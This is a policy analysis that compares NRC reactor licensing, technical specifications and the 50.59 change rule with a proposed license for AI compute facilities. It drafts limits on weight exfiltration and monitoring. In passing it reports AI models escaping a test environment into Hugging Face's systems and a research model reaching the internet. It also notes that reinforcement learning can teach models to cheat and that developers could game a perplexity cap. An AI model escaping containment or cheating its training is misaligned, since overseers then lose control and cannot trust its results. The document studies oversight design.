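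Responsibility is hardest to assign when work fails to meet quality standards. If a builder has to redo a weld because the records for it don't meet NRC standards, the price of the weld doesn't show who is at fault. The industry can call the rework a cost of regulation, while NRC staff would call it bad management.

The NRC handled 195 license amendment requests for the two units, about one every three weeks, according to the slides for NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*. Roberts reports that reviews took 223 days on average and 52 at minimum. The NRC's review concludes that the agency caused no unnecessary delay, partly because it almost always finished by the date the company had requested. But the company chose those dates knowing how long reviews took, so meeting them is weak evidence. Counting the days that crews stood idle waiting for an amendment would be more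 informative.

In the last step, the NRC cleared Unit 3 to load fuel only five days after Southern Nuclear reported, on July 29, 2022, that the unit had met all its acceptance criteria. Testing and inspection also took less time at Unit 4. Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* reports that the main test of the heated plant took 94 days at Unit 3 and 42 at Unit 4. Direct inspection hours fell from about 34,400 to 19,100. The owner of four identical computing halls could reasonably expect the same kind of improvement from one hall to the next.

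### Speed and independence

Reformers argue that licensing, even if it isn't the main cause of delay, is the one a government can fix most directly, and that when reactors aren't built, coal and gas plants keep polluting the air. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 went much further than the ADVANCE Act. Besides the rewrite of the rules and the 18-month limit, it called for caps on hourly fees to enforce the deadlines.

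The NRC estimates that its main licensing proposal would save up to $1.86 billion, less than a tenth of the amount by which Vogtle alone exceeded its $14 billion budget. The estimate probably excludes the value of any plants that companies build because licensing has become easier, which is the benefit reformers care about most.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue against the overhaul in *Fission for Algorithms*. They call the 18-month limit arbitrary because it applies even to designs with no safety record. They also object to a February 2025 order that gave the White House budget office oversight of independent agencies, including the NRC. The May order required the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy Departments on radiation limits, though both want reactors built quickly. An Energy Department pilot program lets some reactors operate without an NRC license, and the NRC has agreed to focus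 on new risks when it later reviews those designs.

Guerra and Khlaaf attribute the hurry to AI companies, which want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Some AI companies have also invested in the reactor developers whose power they hope to buy, which Guerra and Khlaaf consider a conflict of interest.

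Radiation standards are the most technical part of the dispute. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is harmless. They have therefore required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the legal limit. The May order called both the model and ALARA flawed. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model, and that its critics have no well-supported replacement.

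The NRC's July 2026 proposal was milder than the order. It would remove the ALARA requirement but keep the dose limits. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, says designers of new reactors can't tell how much shielding counts as "reasonable", and that the change makes the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Nieh has a point about predictability, but doses could rise even if the limits stay the same. Reactor workers with a measurable dose average roughly 0.1 rem a year, against a limit of 5 rem. On the linear model, someone at the limit would face 50 times more added risk than someone at the average.

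In its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports most of the rewrite but wants the NRC to publish how its commissioners vote and what its staff recommended to them. This would let outsiders see when the commissioners had overruled the staff's objections.

In response to concerns about the NRC's independence, the administration argues that agencies should be accountable to an elected president. That is a serious argument about democracy, but it does little to reassure people who live near a reactor and don't want safety decisions to change with the president. The critics' worry has some basis, because President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025 without stating a cause. There is no operating record yet to show whether the new rules make reactors less safe.

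A compute regulator would face the pressure more directly, because AI companies, which are only customers of the nuclear industry, would be the ones applying for compute licenses.

### What a compute license would inherit

A data center doesn't need nuclear-grade concrete, and ordinary building codes cover its earthquake design, so it would avoid much of what delayed Vogtle. But most of the causes of slow licensing would still apply.

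The first draft of the rules could already contain requirements tied to one technology. The example facility's startup test limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, which suits a site that trains models entirely on its own. A company that trained one model across distant sites would need far more bandwidth, and therefore an exemption. A rule could instead require that nobody be able to copy the weights out within four days without detection. That rule would last longer, but each owner would propose its own way to meet it, and reviewers would need time and skill to judge the proposals.

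Those reviewers would be scarce, because AI companies would compete for the same people. Delays can build up well before a regulator reaches its capacity. Suppose a regulator reviews one application at a time and can finish 12 a year. Applications arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. The average wait before a review starts would be about three months with nine applications a year, but about eleven months with eleven, which is almost twice as long as it takes to build the example facility's first hall.

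Dave and colleagues propose that AI agents for the applicant and the regulator exchange questions and answers, while people make the important safety decisions. They estimate that this would cut a 42-month reactor review to 15 months. Guerra and Khlaaf object to using AI to write licensing documents, because engineers are supposed to come to understand a plant by arguing for its safety. AI licensing would have a further problem because the reviewing model might come from the company under review or one of its competitors.

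Hourly review fees would favor large companies. If a review took 5,000 hours at $318 an hour, it would cost $1.6 million. At $45,000 per chip, that is about 0.04 percent of the cost of the 200-megawatt example facility, but 0.7 percent of the cost of a 10-megawatt site. A charge per megawatt would be fairer to smaller owners, but it would also give the regulator a financial interest in approving more computing power, which would be a conflict of interest if its job includes refusing some of it.

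A federal compute license might accidentally bring back environmental review, because issuing one could count as a federal action that requires it. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that the license covers only security and AI safety, and leaving water, noise and air pollution to the agencies that already handle them.

| Cause | Would a compute license inherit it? | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
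| Rules tied to one technology | Yes | Three owners request the same exemption within a year |
| Scarce reviewers | Yes | Complete applications wait more than a month for a reviewer |
| Costs that favor incumbents | Yes | No new company applies in the second year |
| Requirements that change during construction | Yes, though construction is short | An owner has to rebuild a hall that matched its approved plan |
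| A mandate that rewards caution | Yes, unless the law also counts the cost of delay | Reviewers ask more questions, but the answers change fewer designs |
| Environmental review | Only if the law allows it | Opponents sue to demand a review before a hall can start |
| Nuclear concrete and seismic studies | No | None |

The regulator could watch for excessive caution from its first application. Staff would record whether each question led the owner to change anything or the regulator to add a condition. If 400 questions about the first data hall led to 60 changes and 400 about the fourth led to two, the regulator should probably stop asking most of those questions.

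## Operating limits written into the license

Operators of a running reactor use the technical specifications in its license every day. These state which equipment has to work, how long the plant may run without it, and what the operators must do when that time runs out. The company derives them from the safety analysis and proposes them in its application. The NRC attaches the approved version to the license, so changing it requires a license amendment.

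### What 10 CFR 50.36 requires

The governing federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36 (*Technical specifications*), divides the limits for an operating reactor into several categories.

Safety limits apply to physical quantities, such as pressure and temperature, that could damage the barriers around the radioactive material. If a plant exceeds a limit, the owner must shut it down, notify the NRC and investigate the cause. The plant may not restart until the NRC authorizes it. The limits come directly from the safety analysis. If the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC makes that the limit.

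Limiting safety system settings are the points at which automatic protection acts. The owner must choose them so that the protection corrects a problem before the plant reaches a safety limit. A typical Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor operates at about 2,235 psi, shuts down automatically at about 2,385 psi, and has a safety limit of 2,735 psi.

Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment or performance the plant must have to keep running. Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant still meets its limits. Design features are parts of the design, such as building materials and layout, that would significantly affect safety if changed. Administrative controls cover the organization, procedures, records, audits and reports.

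A reactor has far too many parts for each to have its own limiting condition. Since 1995 the rule has required one for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

1. Instruments that detect significant deterioration of the pipes and vessel holding the reactor coolant, and show it in the control room.
2. A variable, design feature or operating restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point.
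3. Equipment on the main path to controlling a design-basis accident.
4. Equipment whose importance to public safety is clear from past operation or from a probabilistic risk assessment.

These criteria would work for the example facility with little change. The first would cover the records that reveal a leak of model weights. The second would cover the 10-megabit limit on outgoing traffic, because the theft calculation starts from that limit. The third would cover the power cutoffs. The fourth would allow for lessons from accidents, such as the one in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The license should leave out the efficiency of the cooling plant, which meets none of the criteria.

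### A real entry: electrical power

The NRC publishes model specifications for each major reactor design, and owners adapt them to their plants. In the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, entry 3.8.1, on alternating-current power, requires two separate connections to the grid and two emergency diesel generators whenever the reactor is running or still hot.

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
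|---|---|---|
| One grid connection out | Restore it | 72 hours |
| One diesel out | Check the grid connections | 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| | Rule out the same fault in the other diesel, or test it | 24 hours |
| | Restore the diesel | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections out | Restore one | 24 hours |
| One grid connection and one diesel out | Restore either | 12 hours |
| Both diesels out | Restore one | 2 hours |
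| Crew misses a deadline | Reach hot standby, then continue to a cooler state | 6 hours to hot standby |
| Three or more sources out | Follow the default shutdown rule | Immediately |

Another action covers faults that combine. Suppose diesel A and cooling pump B, which runs on diesel B in a blackout, are both out of service. Pump A still works, but it would have no power in a blackout, leaving the plant with no pump. After four hours the crew must treat pump A as out of service too, which usually brings a much shorter deadline.

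The deadline is measured from when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant doesn't meet the condition. If a second part of the same kind fails before the crew has fixed the first, the crew gets some extra time, but not a full new repair period. For example, suppose a valve with a 72-hour deadline fails, a similar valve fails 60 hours later, and the crew repairs the first at hour 70. The second valve is due at hour 96, which is the original deadline plus 24 hours, rather than at hour 132, which would be a full 72 hours after it failed. Without that rule, an owner could keep the plant running indefinitely on overlapping repairs.

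The surveillance requirements in the same entry require the crew to start each diesel about once a month and run it under load for at least an hour. A diesel counts as operable only if its cooling, lubrication, controls and other supporting equipment also work.

### The default shutdown rule

Limiting condition 3.0.3, usually written LCO 3.0.3, applies when a plant has a fault that its specifications don't cover, or when the crew misses a deadline and has no further instructions. The crew must begin preparing to shut down within one hour, then bring the plant to each shutdown state in turn.

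| State | Coolant temperature | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 3, hot standby | 350°F or above | 7 hours |
| Mode 4, hot shutdown | Between 200°F and 350°F | 13 hours |
| Mode 5, cold shutdown | 200°F or below | 37 hours |

All the deadlines count from the moment the rule takes effect. The crew may stop the shutdown if it fixes the fault partway through.

A reactor's coldest shutdown state isn't always its safest. *Change in Technical Specifications End States*, a proposal from the industry task force TSTF, would have plants of one design stop at hot shutdown for many faults rather than cool down further. It lists the benefit as shorter outages, which is a good reason for a regulator to check the argument. There is also a safety argument for stopping there, because a hot plant still makes steam, which can drive a cooling pump without electricity if the fault is in the electrical supply.

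The NRC has also drafted a model amendment that would extend the deadline for some plants to repair one of their containment spray systems from 72 hours to seven days. Another proposal, in the Federal Register (2006), used risk calculations to help plants avoid the hurried shutdown that the default rule would require for certain faults.

### Why the deadlines vary

A simpler license would require the owner to comply or stop operating. The event tree for a loss of grid power, in the safety analysis discussion above, shows what such a license would lack.

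With both diesels available, that tree gives a core damage frequency of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year. With one diesel under repair, the other fails about 2 percent of the time, so the frequency rises to

0.03 × 0.02 × 0.14 = 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

where 0.14 is the chance of core damage once both diesels are out. Over a 72-hour repair, that comes to a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. With both diesels out, the frequency is 0.03 × 0.14 = 4.2 × 10⁻³ a year, and the probability over two hours is about 10 × 10⁻⁷.

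The two deadlines differ by a factor of 36, yet they allow roughly the same risk. If the plant could run for 72 hours without either diesel, the probability would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, about six times the normal risk for a whole year. A bare rule would shut the plant down as quickly for the small fault as for the large one, and a shutdown also carries some risk.

Graded deadlines also make it easier for the crew to be honest about faults. A crew with 72 hours to fix a failing pump can report it without having to shut the reactor down immediately. If every fault meant an immediate shutdown, the crew would have a reason not to look for faults, or to argue that the pump still worked.

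### Three draft limits for the example facility

Reactor specifications refer to operating modes, so a compute license needs them too. The example facility could have three. A hall is *running* when it trains or runs models. It is *paused* when the chips have power but no model trains or produces output. It is *isolated* when it is paused and staff have closed every outside connection.

Each hall should have its own operating mode. The reactor provisions of 10 CFR 50.36 are written for shutting down the whole unit, but the provisions for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel let the owner shut down only the affected part of the process. The second approach is a better model for four halls that can run separately.

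The first entry requires two copies of an activity log that records every job, who started it, and what its models did. The second allows only the outside connections listed in the license. The third requires evaluation results at set points in a large training run, as in the staged consent described earlier.

| Entry | Condition | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | One copy unavailable | Restore it | 72 hours |
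| | Both copies unavailable | Start no new jobs | Immediately |
| | | Restore one copy | 1 hour |
| | Staff miss a deadline | Pause the hall | 1 hour |
| Outside connections | Staff find an unapproved connection | Disconnect it | Immediately |
| | | Notify the regulator | 1 hour |
| | | Show that no weights left and no model used it | 24 hours |
| | Staff can't do one of these in time | Isolate the hall until the regulator agrees to a restart | 15 minutes |
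| Evaluations | Run has passed a set point and results are outstanding | Deliver the results | 7 days |
| | Results are overdue | Pause the run | 1 hour |

A rule that stopped the hall whenever either copy of the log was down would be expensive. At the chip costs used earlier, an idle hall loses about $32,000 an hour. If each copy were down for an hour of maintenance once a month, at different times, the stoppages would cost about $770,000 a year, even though the other copy could still keep a complete record each time.

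The outside connection needs the shortest deadlines. An unapproved link bypasses the devices that limit outgoing traffic, and an ordinary 10-gigabit link could carry out the 2 terabytes of weights in 27 minutes, or in less than seven if they were compressed to a quarter of the size. The weights may be gone before anyone finds the link, so frequent checks protect them more than short deadlines do. A link installed at a random time will exist for an average of 12 hours before staff find it if they check daily, and three and a half days if they check weekly.

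The evaluation deadline allows training to continue for seven days while results are outstanding. The facility performs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so a run that passed its first set point at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could grow by 30 percent before it had to pause. Evaluators could still finish their work on the saved copy during the pause.

Each entry also needs a periodic test:

- Once a week, staff run a known job and check that both copies of the activity log record it correctly.
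- Once a day, staff compare the hall's connections with the approved list. Every three months, someone from outside the company traces the cables.
- Every three months, the regulator gives the evaluators a model whose abilities it already knows and compares their results with its own.

The last test resembles calibrating an instrument. Without it, an owner could submit every report on time even if the underlying evaluation no longer measured anything.

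For faults that no entry covers, the license could have its own default rule requiring the operator to pause the affected hall within an hour. A reactor needs 37 hours to reach cold shutdown partly because cooling thick steel too quickly can damage it. Chips don't have this problem, and a training run can restart from a saved copy. If the hall serves customers, a hospital or a bank may depend on the model, so the license could allow a day to move those customers elsewhere, unless the model itself was the danger.

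A paused data hall still contains the model weights, so the limits on connections and guards have to apply in every mode. Similarly, the Westinghouse reactor specifications include a separate entry for electrical power during shutdown, because the fuel still needs cooling.

Most of these deadlines are judgments. The diesel calculation was based on failure rates, and nobody has such rates for unlogged AI activity. A regulator would have to start with cautious figures and revise them as records accumulated.

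### The missing safety limit

The three draft entries cover records, connections and tests, but none limits what the model can do. Safety limits restrict how a reactor operates, and they work because engineers know how much pressure a steel vessel can take. Nobody has found a quantity with a known safe range for AI models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a lower number means better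 prediction.

OpenAI measures this loss on its own unpublished computer code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, and 0.76 means 47 percent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50 percent, but doesn't know what they will be.

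Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal for OpenAI on November 30. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that their proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

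Perplexity has the advantage that a regulator could calculate it before anyone had decided which abilities to test for. Unlike a limit on FLOP, it also accounts for better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures on December 4 and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

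| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is less capable than two of the others. A license that prohibited loss below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

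OpenAI's longer record shows the same problem. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4's level might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov estimated that capability among models with the same perplexity rose 6.9 points a year on a standard index. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 percent as fast (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the result held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov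 isn't sure the result would hold, and the slowdown could be smaller because companies would put more effort into the stages the cap didn't cover.

Kaplan also objects to that shift. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which can teach it to cheat, so a cap could push companies toward the riskier part of training. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train, a problem Anthropic raises, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

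Comparing loss across companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. One company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and reports a loss of 0.77 per token. The other divides it into 1,700 tokens and reports 0.59, so its model appears to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since its models use more tokens per word. OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, because a regulator could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

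Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet do terribly on any test passage containing a Z. A developer could use a subtler version of this trick. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68 and the limit is 0.70. If one symbol makes up 1 in 500 tokens, the developer could train the model to give that symbol a probability 22,000 times lower than it otherwise would. This adds 10 to the loss on that symbol and 0.02 to the average loss, so the model appears to be at the limit but is almost as useful as before.

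Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger system. For a compute license, it would work better as a trigger for review than as a safety limit. The regulator would use it, like the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the draft approval, to identify which runs to examine. The regulator would have to run the test itself, using its own secret passages. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, according to the Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan's post discusses placing outside evaluators inside companies.

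Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would give a fuller picture, but someone would still have to decide what score was too high. A reactor vessel's pressure limit comes from the strength of its steel, whereas the limit for any of these measures would come from an agreement about how far to go before pausing to assess.

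### Limits that OpenAI already sets for itself

Limits on how a company operates its models are more developed. In November 2026, OpenAI said it trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞. In a reactor license, the ban on internet access would be an operating restriction, and the automatic stop would be a limiting safety system setting.

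A second condition is a time limit on halting a model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that does this within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails, so the condition already includes a fallback state.

An inspector could test the 35-second limit much as a reactor crew tests a diesel generator, by ordering a stop without warning and timing the response. If 59 randomly chosen jobs all stopped in time, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of all jobs would have stopped in time during that drill.

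However, the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to act. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring surfaced concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The whole sequence could therefore take about 61 minutes. In that time, the example facility's limited connection could carry 4.5 gigabytes out of the facility, less than 1 percent of the compressed weights. But a model attacking another company's network could do a great deal in an hour, so a license should set a time limit for the whole sequence as well as for its last step.

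The license needs to define the internet ban more exactly. A model with no direct connection might still reach the internet through a shared service, such as one that downloads software for training jobs. Unless the definition covers indirect routes, the owner and the inspector would argue about what "live" means.

OpenAI can also change these conditions at any time, and it judges its own compliance. After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and decided itself when to resume. A reactor owner that exceeds a safety limit needs the NRC's permission to restart.

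## Which changes need the regulator's approval first

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a reactor's owner decides whether a change needs the NRC's approval first, using a test that the NRC wrote, and keeps records that inspectors can check. Owners replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update software throughout a plant's life. The NRC would have time for little else if it had to approve every change, but if it reviewed none, the plant could gradually become different from the one it licensed.

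The test doesn't establish that a change is safe. Engineers have to do that beforehand, under separate rules on design and quality.

### How the test works

The current rule is *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the online federal code (eCFR). The owner first checks whether a change would require new technical specifications. If it would, the change needs a license amendment.

Otherwise the owner screens the change by asking whether it affects anything the safety analysis report relies on, including the job a piece of equipment has to do, how operators control it, and the calculations showing that it will work. Repainting a corridor doesn't affect any of these, but replacing an emergency pump with one that starts more slowly does, and so does changing a procedure in a way that gives operators less time to respond. Tests and experiments that the report doesn't describe go through the same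 process.

The owner then compares a change that screens in with eight criteria. It needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident in the safety analysis.
2. Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions.
3. Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analyzed accident.
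4. Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction.
5. Make possible a type of accident that the analysis doesn't cover.
6. Make possible a malfunction with a result that the analysis doesn't cover.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel.
8. Depart from a method of calculation that the safety analysis uses. The owner may adjust a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another that the NRC has approved for that purpose.

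Whether a change needs the regulator's approval first doesn't depend on its size or cost. An owner may be able to replace a component weighing hundreds of tons without approval, yet need approval to install a new valve.

In 2000 the NRC endorsed guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, that gives rough figures for what counts as a "minimal" increase. An accident can become up to 10 percent more frequent, and a component can become up to twice as likely to malfunction. The calculated dose from an accident can rise by up to a tenth of the difference between the current figure and the legal limit. If the current figure is 10 rem and the limit is 25 rem, the dose can rise to 11.5 rem.

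The next change starts from 11.5 rem, because the rule measures each change against the analysis as updated for earlier changes. Ten such changes would in principle raise the dose to 19.8 rem without NRC approval.

The owner must write down why each change made under the rule didn't need an amendment. It keeps records of physical changes until the license ends, and records of procedures and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. The agency may therefore not learn of a change until two years after the owner made it, unless an inspector selects it for review sooner.

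### License amendments and the timing of hearings

An owner that needs an amendment applies to the NRC, which publishes a notice and lets affected people request a hearing. Staff then review the change and explain their decision in writing. Even simple cases take months. PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut* (2026), which summarizes the NRC's March proposal on hearings, lists small power increases based on better measurement among the "highly expedited" cases, with a six-month review.

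Waiting for a hearing could delay a change by most of a year. In 1980, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC had to hold any requested hearing before a license amendment took effect. The case concerned the release of radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Congress responded in January 1983 with a law that lets the NRC put an amendment into effect while a hearing request is pending if the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration".

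Under the test reproduced in FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*, the amendment must not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already analyzed, create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. The owner must submit its own analysis of these points with the application. The NRC normally waits 60 days after publishing its notice, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Shares Safe Nuclear License Updates from Late 2025*, but can act sooner, for instance if waiting would force the plant to shut down.

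The wording is close to that of 50.59, with "significant" in place of "more than minimal". The two tests combine as follows.

| Effect of the change | NRC approval | Hearing, if someone requests one |
|---|---|---|
| No more than a minimal increase in risk | Not needed | None |
| More than minimal, but not significant | Needed | Can come after the change |
| Significant increase, or a new kind of accident | Needed | Must come before the change |

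A hearing held after a change takes effect does little good if the change can't be undone. When the NRC was drafting its rules under the 1983 law, its lawyers noted that Congress wanted the agency to be especially careful with irreversible amendments, though irreversibility alone doesn't make a hazard significant. A compute license should probably be stricter about irreversible changes, because if an amendment let the owner send a model's weights outside the facility, a hearing six months later couldn't recover the copies.

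### Millstone and the 1999 rewrite

The original 1962 rule required approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", which included any change that "may" increase the probability of an accident. Read literally, that covered even the smallest increase. Owners often read it more loosely, and the NRC did little about this until the mid-1990s.

At Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut, workers routinely moved the entire reactor core into the spent fuel pool during refueling, although the safety analysis assumed that they would normally move about a third. They were required to wait 250 hours after shutdown but sometimes began after 65, when the fuel was still giving off much more heat. George Galatis, an engineer at the company that owned the plant, objected for years within the company and petitioned the NRC in 1995.

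Investigators then found many more differences between the Millstone plants and their documents. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were shut down. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never did. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million and asked every reactor owner in the country to explain how it knew its plant matched its design basis.

The NRC's staff also had to work out what the rule meant. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, acknowledged that industry practice differed from what the staff expected in some areas and that other areas had no guidance.

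The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase" and defined the disputed terms. It also dropped "unreviewed safety question", because people had confused whether a change was safe with whether the NRC needed to review it. Owners had asked if they could install equipment while waiting for approval to use it. The NRC said they could, at their own risk, as long as the installation and testing didn't require approval.

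The new wording settled many arguments about proposed changes. It did less to prevent the kind of drift seen at Millstone, where a practice became routine without anyone applying the test, because the rule only works when people notice that they are making a change.

### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in San Onofre's Unit 2 in January 2010 and Unit 3 a year later. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes that carry hot, slightly radioactive water from the reactor, and the heat boils clean water around them. Utility Dive reported that the new tubes used an alloy that resisted corrosion better but transferred about 10 percent less heat, so the new generators were larger and had more tubes.

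The company got amendments for a few items in the technical specifications, such as tube inspections and repairs. It concluded under 50.59 that the rest of the replacement needed no approval. NRC inspectors looked at that evaluation before the installation and found nothing wrong.

On January 31, 2012, a steam generator tube in Unit 3 at San Onofre began to leak, and the operators shut the reactor down. The company estimated the public dose at 0.00005 millirem, compared with an annual limit of 100 millirem. But more than 100 tubes had worn against each other after less than a year of use. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, traced the wear to a design error. The designers had underestimated how severe conditions inside the generators would be, and the tubes vibrated.

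The company asked to restart Unit 2 at 70 percent power for up to 150 days. In May 2013, a licensing board ruled that the NRC's informal process for approving the restart was in effect a license amendment, which would have entitled opponents to a hearing. Weeks later the company announced it would close both units permanently, and the commissioners vacated the ruling because it no longer mattered. A settlement left the utilities with more than $1.4 billion of the cost, according to Utility Dive.

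A 2014 report by the NRC's inspector general on how the agency had overseen the use of 50.59 found that inspectors had missed a chance in 2009 to spot weaknesses in the company's screening and evaluation. The screening had not mentioned changes to at least 14 calculation methods listed in the safety analysis. The team that investigated the leak in 2012 never recorded whether the replacement had needed a license amendment. Over ten years, the company had submitted six updates to the plant's safety analysis, but the NRC had documented only two reviews of them, as World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports.

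A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that the company should have requested an amendment, and that the NRC wouldn't have approved the design. But Dapas and colleagues concluded that the company's decision not to request one was consistent with the rule. They thought the rule needed no revision, though they called for more training and clearer guidance. They also found a minor violation, because the company had treated a switch from one computer program to another as a small adjustment to its method. In their view, 50.59 was never meant to catch design errors, and nobody had recognized this one when the company applied the test.

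They are right that filling in the forms correctly wouldn't have revealed the error. But an amendment would have required NRC engineers to examine the design before the company installed it, which is the main reason to require approval. The engineers might not have found the problem, and the former official was judging in hindsight. Self-screening is weakest when owners are wrong about their designs, because they evaluate a change using the same mistaken calculations that made it look safe.

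### The July 2026 proposals

The NRC wants to make the test more flexible in two ways. One proposal would let owners use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction. Owners would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve defense in depth and safety margins. The other six criteria would still apply as written.

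If a worn valve becomes three times as likely to fail, and its failures previously contributed 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency, the change adds 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Existing NRC guidance on risk treats an increase below 10⁻⁶ a year as very small. The rule of thumb about doubling would require an amendment for this change, but a threshold like the NRC's would let the owner proceed, which seems sensible.

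The same method can also be stricter than the old rule of thumb. In the event tree for a loss of grid power, each emergency diesel fails to start 2 percent of the time. A change that raised one diesel's failure rate to 3.5 percent would not double it, but would raise the core damage frequency by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. But the risk calculation would be optional, so the owner could use it for the valve and keep the old rule of thumb for the diesel. "The name of the game right now is optionality," the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, according to Power Magazine. Owners who use risk results for some changes should have to use them for all the changes their model covers.

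Under the second proposal, which concerns methods of calculation, the NRC would approve a program for checking computer models instead of reviewing each new model. Owners often need an amendment to replace a decades-old model with a more accurate one, which discourages improvement. The program would have to verify that the software solves its equations correctly, validate the results against evidence, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Each method would still need a program tailored to it. The NRC cites similar guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the credibility of models.

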